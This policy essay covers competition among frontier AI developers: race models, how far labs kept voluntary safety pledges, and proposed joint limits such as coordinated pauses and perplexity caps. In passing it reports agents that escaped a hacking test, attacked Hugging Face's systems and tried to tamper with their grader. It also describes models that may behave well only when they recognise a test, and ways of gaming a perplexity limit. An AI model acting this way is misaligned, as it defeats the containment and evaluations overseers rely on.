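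Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. If firms have little trust that their rival is rational, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while if trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or race until disaster, and faster detection can do harm. A firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, but if both firms wait, neither stops. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is even faster.

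### The prize and the uncounted danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by Li Gan of Texas A&M University, gives two reasons why competing labs go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. The first is the prize, the extra profit that goes to the commercial leader. The second is that a catastrophe caused by one lab would wipe out every lab's business, but each lab counts only its own loss.

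In Gan's main example, three labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they spend half of their computing power on making models more capable, finish in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes these figures, taking the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He finds that under a common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6 percent. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk would still be 47 percent.

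Gan compares the two cases by asking how much danger a month's delay would have to remove to be worthwhile. Under the common rule, the delay must lower the total hazard over the period by 0.0025 to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing lab would need a reduction of about 0.083: 0.0025 for the later profits, 0.005 because of the danger it doesn't count, and 0.075 because of the prize.

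The prize's share of the extra risk depends on which cause Gan removes first, although these figures alone suggest that the prize causes nearly all of it. If he first stops early arrival from helping a lab to win the prize, the risk falls from 75 percent to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap to the risk under the common rule. If he instead starts by making each lab count all the danger that its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the prize's pull closes the remaining 39 percent of the gap. The prize's average share over the two orders is 65 percent.

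The order of removal matters because the two causes multiply each other, so removing either one weakens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger behaves as if every advantage of speed, including a better chance at the prize, were three times as large. When Gan starts from a 25 percent risk of catastrophe, the prize accounts for 69 percent of the gap if he removes it first and 20 percent if he removes it second.

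These percentages don't measure the real industry. Gan chose the speed of the race in advance, found that discounting and uncounted danger could not fully explain it, and then made the prize attractive enough to account for the rest. The reasoning about how the two causes interact is more reliable than the numbers.

In the main version of the model, more labs make the race more dangerous. The risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Each added lab means that every lab counts a smaller share of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from. This version assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs. If each new lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

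His most unexpected result is that labs would slow to the pace set by the common rule, even without adopting it, if every lab published each capability finding immediately. No lab could get ahead of the others, and each lab's research would advance them all equally, so each would weigh the danger against the benefit as the whole industry would. In practice, a company can delay or withhold findings, and those it does publish also reach foreign rivals and anyone who would misuse them.

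One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. If every lab in Gan's model devotes 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the risk falls only to about 54 percent. Adding a common limit on speed to the same safety work would bring the risk to about 4 percent. This is a reason to doubt that safety audits alone can replace pacing.

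### What rivals learn about each other

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies rivals who, unlike the labs in Gan's model, don't know where they stand. It adds luck to the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which more information could make disaster more likely. The state with the better technology is then more likely, but not certain, to win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. In one example, the conclusion about information changes at a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a state has about a 65 percent chance of winning if its lead equals a tenth of all the speed it could gain by abandoning safety.

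When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart. Both can then be careful, because the one behind has little hope of winning and the one ahead has little to fear. But they may instead find that they are close, and cut safety to get ahead. In a highly decisive race the second effect is stronger, so it is safer if each state knows only its own capability. In a less decisive race openness is safer, because luck largely decides the winner and a state gains little by cutting safety.

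Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have calmed that race. New information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the United States that the Soviet satellite programme was further along than it had thought. Eisenhower then gave new priority to the American programme, which he had allowed to drift. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

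Their warning about close rivals seems to conflict with the advice to reveal internal progress because the two models allow different responses. The states choose a level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only make them hurry. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* keep adjusting their speed, so each knows that its rival will respond if it sees the other speed up. AI developers can also keep adjusting their speed, which favours openness, at least when the hazard is high enough for both to prefer pacing.

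### When rules help and when pledges are enough

A regulator could change the incentives directly, but might also slow down work that does more good than harm. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) study this tradeoff in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. They use an evolutionary model, in which developers copy those who are doing well rather than calculate the best strategy, so profitable strategies spread.

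Suppose each developer can work safely, which is slower and more expensive, or unsafely, which is 1.5 times as fast but risks a disaster in which the developer loses everything it has gained. If the risk of disaster is below one third, unsafe work spreads and leaves the developers better off as a group. If the risk is above about 78 percent, safe work spreads without regulation. Between these values, unsafe work spreads even though developers would be better off if all worked safely, so this is the only range in which a regulator has a problem to fix.

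A blanket penalty for unsafe work discourages it even when the risk is low, and a regulator may not know the risk of a new technology until it is too late. Han and colleagues therefore propose letting developers pledge to work safely on condition that their rival does too, with a penalty only for those who make the pledge and then break it. A developer that refuses to sign faces no penalty, but it can't expect others to hold back. In the model, the pledge makes unsafe work much rarer where it is a problem, without reducing it where it is useful.

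The pledge still works only if the other signatory or an outside institution can detect and punish cheating. The result also assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that took the risk, which fits ordinary products better than catastrophes. If the disaster also hurt the public, work that seemed useful to the developers as a group could leave everyone else worse off.

### Which assumptions carry the results

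Other reasonable models lead to very different conclusions. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe has no effect on how fast players move. Each player faces the same danger whether it waits or deploys, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger matters because a firm's restraint can lead its rival to hold back too. Whether developers would slow down therefore depends largely on whether they believe their rivals would respond to restraint.

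One experiment suggests that people respond more to rivals than to danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. Unsafe moves were faster and paid more, but could raise a player's own risk of a setback to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants chose unsafe moves about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60, contrary to the researchers' prediction. In an analysis not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent did, and falling behind also tended to encourage unsafe moves. The participants weren't running AI companies, but if executives behave similarly, a higher risk may do less to slow a race than the economic models imply.

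Real developers also differ from one another. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence. It points out that a frontrunner that knows exactly what the technology requires may be confident enough of winning to race. When the requirements are uncertain, neither side can be sure of winning.

Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagree, the more optimistic firm can lead both to race. Suppose that in the earlier example one firm estimates the hazard at 0.2 a year and the other at 0.05. The second firm expects racing to be worth 6.7 and pacing only 5, so it races. The first firm can't reduce the danger by staying behind, so it races too, even though it believes each year brings an 18 percent chance of disaster.

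The same thing happens if a firm merely suspects that its rival is this optimistic. When Zuckerberg says that companies can already move at a safe speed, his competitors have some reason to think that Meta would not join them in pacing. More promises from the worried companies would not help. Evidence about the hazard that convinced the optimists might help, because the second firm in the example would prefer pacing once its estimate rose above 0.1. The firms would also have to agree on where the safety threshold is, and a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to believe that safety research has caught up.

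The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* care only about profit, so a disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the losses to society. It would be harder if a firm's leaders wanted to be first for its own sake. Some harms hardly threaten a developer's profits, such as a false arrest after a facial recognition error that nobody traces back to the company. The hazard to the firm is then close to zero, and at zero hazard, racing is worth 10 in the example, twice as much as pacing.

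## What have developers promised jointly, and have they kept it?

A developer that wonders whether its rivals would hold back can look at how they have kept earlier promises. The record goes back to September 2016, when Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a non-profit where companies and their critics could work out good practice together. Apple joined within months, and half the board seats went to people from outside industry. Human Rights Watch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre for research on catastrophic risk, also became members. Members endorsed general principles, such as opposing uses of AI that would violate human rights, but nobody was responsible for checking whether companies followed them.

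Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that it had not seen the Partnership change how its corporate members behaved, and that it increasingly disagreed with other members about banning facial recognition for mass surveillance. Over four days that June, IBM had already left the facial recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft had said they would not sell the software to American police for the time being. The protests then under way over the killing of George Floyd probably influenced those decisions more than the Partnership did.

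### The White House commitments of 2023

The next promises were more specific. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023, eight more companies joined them in September, and Apple followed a year later. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect their models from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-made sounds and pictures, report publicly what their models can and can't do, study harms such as bias, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The list included concerns of both catastrophic-risk researchers and AI ethics communities. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance or penalize companies that broke their promises.

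The July text applied only to models more powerful overall than any already on the market. A company could therefore have kept its commitment without doing anything about GPT-4, then the leading model. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best one.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined what all 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and gave a company a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76 percent, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

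The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13.

Every company reported what its models could do, which also promotes its products. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of a model. They averaged either 17 or 23 percent, depending on whether Palantir gets no points, as in the paper's text, or full marks, as in its table. They scored best on labelling AI-made sounds and pictures, with 92 percent, but half of the companies had no models that produce either and got most of their points for that reason.

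A company can score low without having broken its promise, because companies have good reasons to keep their security arrangements private and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A score can also overstate what a company has done. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The study also can't show which of these things the companies would have done without promising to.

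The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent. Membership earned a company one point, for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, but that point accounts for only about 3 of the 34 percentage points between the two groups.

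The Forum's published guidance on carrying out safety commitments may have helped its members, but they are also among the largest developers, with more staff to do the work and write it up. Inflection, the only July 2023 signatory that did not join the Forum, scored 37 percent, so signing early doesn't seem to be enough to make a company careful. It is also hard to judge how well the Forum does its main job, because its members mostly keep private what they tell one another about dangerous capabilities.

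### The safety frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In its framework, each company would say what level of risk it considers intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

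The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, assessed nine companies in the latest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven of them had signed in Seoul, and five of those seven had published a framework by the summer of 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The other two, Mistral, in France, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that had signed as Zhipu, had not. Nor had Alibaba or DeepSeek, the two companies in the index that did not sign.

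It is harder to tell whether companies would follow their frameworks. The index's reviewers found that the frameworks rarely include measurable thresholds. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal safety advisers, and xAI has no procedure linking dangerous test results to release decisions. A company with a framework like that could release almost any model without clearly breaking its commitments.

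Governments did no better at keeping their own promise. In Seoul, they agreed to identify thresholds for severe risk and to develop proposals before the Paris summit. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, the summit's draft statement did not mention these thresholds or how governments would develop them.

The index also grades how safely companies behave in general. Up to 3 June 2026, the institute's staff collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The best grade in the area covering plans to control systems at least as capable as people was a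 D+.

These grades are informed opinions rather than measurements of compliance. The institute had to assume that companies' official reports were truthful, and two of the 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's call to prohibit superintelligence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of the reviewers are prominent advocates who share the institute's fears. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and adapt their models, since those customers can add their own safety controls.

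The Future of Life Institute (2026) says it wants the index to create reputational pressure that offsets the commercial pressure on companies. Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. Five of the nine companies answered it, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. A bad grade puts little pressure on a company if its customers and investors don't care about it.

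### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the other could test the models' underlying behavior.

Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and blackmailing people in invented scenarios. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Claude or better. OpenAI found that Claude refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

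Anthropic and OpenAI managed this during a dispute. Shortly before they published, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

The exercise was easy to agree to because neither company risked much. It had what Askell and colleagues call Low Exposure, because if one company had done a poor job, the other would have lost some staff time. Neither had to hand over its model weights or its plans, and each could see for itself whether the other had done the work. But the models were already on sale, so the results could not affect their release, and neither company had to slow down. The exercise shows that close rivals can inspect each other's products, but it is much weaker evidence that they could agree on a pace of development.

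### Promises that depend on a rival

OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

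A promise like this could make a race safer. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader cuts corners on safety because the runner-up might overtake it, and a runner-up that was sure to drop out would remove that pressure. But the leader would have to know in advance that OpenAI would consider it value-aligned and safety-conscious. The charter leaves this judgement to OpenAI, which would have to give up the race if it decided that the leader qualified. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever applied the clause. A breach would be hard to prove, because OpenAI could always say that no rival had met the conditions.

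Anthropic made a firmer promise in September 2023, when it introduced a Responsible Scaling Policy under which it would pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

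Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop on its own while competitors continued. The company argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It had also hoped its policy would encourage governments to make similar rules for everyone, but they had been slow to do so. In place of the pledge, it promised to report regularly on its models' risks and to publish plans for reducing them.

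The index's reviewers thought the change had done damage well beyond Anthropic. One wrote that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute recommended that Anthropic reverse it. The reviewers also found that OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its commitments to pause, and that Meta had weakened its own.

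Anthropic's argument for tying a pause to having a lead makes some sense. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down alone while level with its rival loses profit without making anyone safer. A firm well ahead of its rivals has more room for caution. But outsiders will find it hard to tell whether Anthropic has such a lead, and the company is free to decide that it doesn't.

The old pledge also let rivals count on at least one competitor to stop at a dangerous point, which might have made them more willing to stop too. Now that Anthropic has withdrawn one promise because competition made it too burdensome, a rival has reason to trust the next one less. If several companies' standards depend on what the others do, one company that relaxes its standards can also allow the rest to relax theirs.

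Anthropic partially paused in August 2026, six months after it dropped the pledge, so the pledge was not the only thing that could make it stop.

Shortly before the index appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute notes that such a pause would require several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that all could verify. Neither company offered to go first or said what would trigger or end a pause, so their endorsements don't require them to do anything until the terms are worked out.

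### Which promises lasted

Companies have most reliably kept promises that demanded little of them, such as describing a model's abilities, which attracts customers, and testing a rival's released models, which takes a few people's time. They have a weaker record on expensive work that outsiders can't see, such as guarding model weights. Four of the leading developers also loosened their pledges to pause as the competition grew.

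Companies also seem more likely to keep a promise when outsiders can check whether they have. Outsiders can see whether a framework exists, but a promise to protect children is so vague that it is hard to tell whether a company has kept it. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that commitments state what would count as evidence of success, apply to the companies that can carry them out, and require a public report, for instance after six months.

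The law may account for some of the results credited to voluntary promises. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. The voluntary commitment came first and may have made those rules easier to write, but frameworks published just before the law requires them do little to show that voluntary promises work. There are also too few cases to separate the effect of a well-written promise from the effect of close public scrutiny on a large company.

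### Two agreements in late 2026

On 29 September 2026, the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text calls for four layers of control at each company. The company monitors its models for dangers, including the risk that they accidentally break into other computer systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an external auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the whole process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards.

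Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the meeting but did not sign the accord.

At a meeting on 3 December, the administration and the signatories set the dates for the auditors and board committees. Reuters reported that the companies also agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal teams and announce how they will introduce their controls, and that they would have minimum internal standards in place a month later.

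The accord therefore improves on the 2023 commitments in one respect, since anyone will be able to ask each company in January who its auditor is. The auditor's findings may be harder to learn, because its reports go to the board committee and accounts of the accord mention no duty to publish them. The first deadline is at the end of December, so it is too early to say whether the companies are complying.

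In the Paris call for AI safety and security of 9 November 2026, developers promise to report their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts test the models, and build in ways to shut them down. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will also put non-sensitive test results into a shared public repository. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

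If the companies keep these promises, outsiders could compare one developer's test results with another's, which neither the 2023 commitments nor the accord allows. But the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties (Libnanews, *International security of the AI*, 2026), so a company that has published nothing two years from now could still say it is working on its results.

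The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed, along with ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Britain and Japan took part in the meeting but are not listed as signatories. BetaKit reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed either, although the call remains open to them.

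Four civil-society organisations also signed, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026): LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations. The first three work on the safety of advanced AI, and none of the four is known mainly for work on bias, labour or surveillance. The Partnership on AI, despite its weaknesses, had included human rights groups.

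The table shows which of the main developers joined each effort. The Seoul column lists only companies that signed at the summit itself.

| Developer | White House 2023–24 | Frontier Model Forum | Seoul 2024 | White House Accord 2026 | Paris call 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
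| Meta | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cohere | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Nvidia | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| xAI | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Mistral | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Z.ai | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Alibaba | no | no | no | no | no |
| DeepSeek | no | no | no | no | no |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI joined all five. Of the three Chinese developers, only Z.ai joined any, and it had not published the framework it promised in Seoul. American companies therefore have almost no record from which to judge whether their Chinese rivals would keep to a joint limit.

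## What could make a joint limit on AI development hold?

Neither the White House accord nor the Paris call limits how fast companies develop AI. Amodei had asked for such a limit in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. One of his reasons was that AI systems had begun to help build their own successors, which is known as recursive self-improvement. Like the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, he feared that people would not be able to keep up.

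His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test of their hacking skills and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents worked together without any person directing the individual steps, and tried to tamper with the program grading them.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He argues that researchers can learn much from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

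His plan has three steps. Companies would let independent evaluators work inside them, with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of development. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would take in evaluators too. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Holding back releases would be a much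 weaker limit. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because they did so during an internal test.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race. A limit that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader more than the companies trying to overtake it. A joint limit therefore needs a reason for the companies that are behind to join, as well as a way to catch cheating.

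### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation, such as the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), but can see much of what a company's own staff see. Evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated safety practices, including during model training, and would report incidents. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks.

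In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether pacing holds can depend on how long a company can cheat in secret. Evaluators could shorten that time by telling rivals when a company has sped up, without revealing its research.

METR has shown that an outsider can measure a company's pace. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was asking for a slowdown at the time, so the finding was awkward for it, which is some evidence that METR was independent. But Anthropic had invited the review, and METR had no power to make the company slow down.

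Rosenbacke and colleagues think the main weakness of today's evaluators is that they can inspect and warn but can't stop anything. Evaluators can also miss things. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outsider with the same access might not have been any quicker. Rivals may also distrust evaluators whom the company chooses and pays, as with the accord's auditors.

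Evaluators would also have to be careful about what they publish, because a company's rivals could speed up if they learned that its unreleased models were about to overtake theirs.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a scheme for when AI companies should stop. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. Researchers then study the danger and prepare safeguards, and the companies resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds.

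Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a coordinated pause. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In the second, developers agree beforehand when they will pause. In the third, they hire a single auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the strictest, the law requires both the tests and the pauses.

Coordinated pausing removes the penalty for being the only company to stop. OpenAI faced that penalty when it paused in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards. Amodei had written in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to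 it, and coordinated pausing would make that a rule.

A company might test less thoroughly if a dangerous result would stop its rivals as well as itself, since that would make it unpopular with them. A single auditor reduces this problem because the company no longer decides how thorough the testing is.

False alarms are harder to avoid. Suppose five companies each test two models a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 5 percent of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is then about 40 percent, and a single false alarm stops all five companies. Members would soon want easier tests, which would miss more real dangers.

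The models may also make the tests less reliable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects models to become better at recognising when they are being tested, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass and still be dangerous.

### An industry standards body

In July 2026, Hassabis called for an American organisation, funded mostly by the industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

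Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body with the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and in September they hoped to launch it by early 2027. According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors.

Common standards would help companies that are willing to be careful but disagree about what care requires. If they all used the same tests and auditors, a company could compare its rivals' behaviour with its own, and would find it harder to justify relaxing its standards by claiming that others already had.

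The plan leaves out the compulsory membership, penalties and federal oversight that give FINRA its force. Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public have to belong to FINRA, which can fine them or expel them from the business, and a federal agency oversees it. The three AI companies also wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they decided to go ahead without the government. No one has said how the new body would punish a member, and a member that disliked its decisions could presumably leave. Unlike the nuclear industry's inspection scheme, the body would also have no government regulator behind it.

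Smaller companies worry about who will write the standards. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but objects to leaving others out of the decision. Giving smaller developers and independent experts seats on the board could address part of his complaint. However, a standard that required very expensive testing would still favour large companies.

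### A shared limit on capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Pachocki proposed a more direct limit. He asked developers to agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold.

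If companies agreed in advance on a number that marks where the danger begins, they would have less room to argue about it when one of them wanted to release a model.

The number Pachocki has in mind is based on perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). Lower perplexity means better predictions. To measure it, researchers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. If that probability is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

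OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token, p₂ to the second and so on,

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

The table shows what OpenAI observed as its models' scores fell. The middle column converts each score into a typical probability for the correct token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

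| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| below 0.80 | above 45% | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | further abilities, not yet known |

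Small improvements in prediction have come with large changes in what the models can do. Pachocki admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. A limit based on perplexity can therefore slow companies down before a new ability appears, but it doesn't help them predict what that ability will be.

Companies that have to stay within a perplexity limit would have a reason to manipulate the measurement. They would want their models to look worse than they are, whereas on most AI tests they want them to look better. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.8. Its developer could submit a version that spreads probability more evenly across tokens and gives the correct one only 0.5. The log-perplexity for that token would rise from 0.22 to 0.69, but the model would still rank it first and would be about as useful. An inspector with full access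 to the model could probably detect this.

A company could also get around the limit without cheating. Reasoning step by step before answering makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. A company at the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and spend the money on better reasoning. Pachocki proposes using perplexity alongside other measurements, which would help if those measurements covered reasoning.

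Companies would also be hard to compare. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal code (The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026)), so outsiders can't reproduce its scores. A rival's model could also score badly on that code just because its training data was different. Microsoft's head of AI said that different labs' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. A neutral body could test every model on a secret set of texts, but the companies would first have to agree on what to include.

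Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date for it. He gave one example of what might allow companies to go past a limit, a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning, but did not say who would decide whether the successor was good enough. Until developers settle these points, a company can support the idea of a joint limit without changing what it does.

### Counting chips

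Training a frontier model takes many specialised chips, which are easier to track than ideas. The AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, relies on this. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. The two countries would pause frontier development in 2035 and resume in 2040.

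Inspections address the fear that the other side will use a pause to catch up in secret. Rivals have accepted inspections before. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites.

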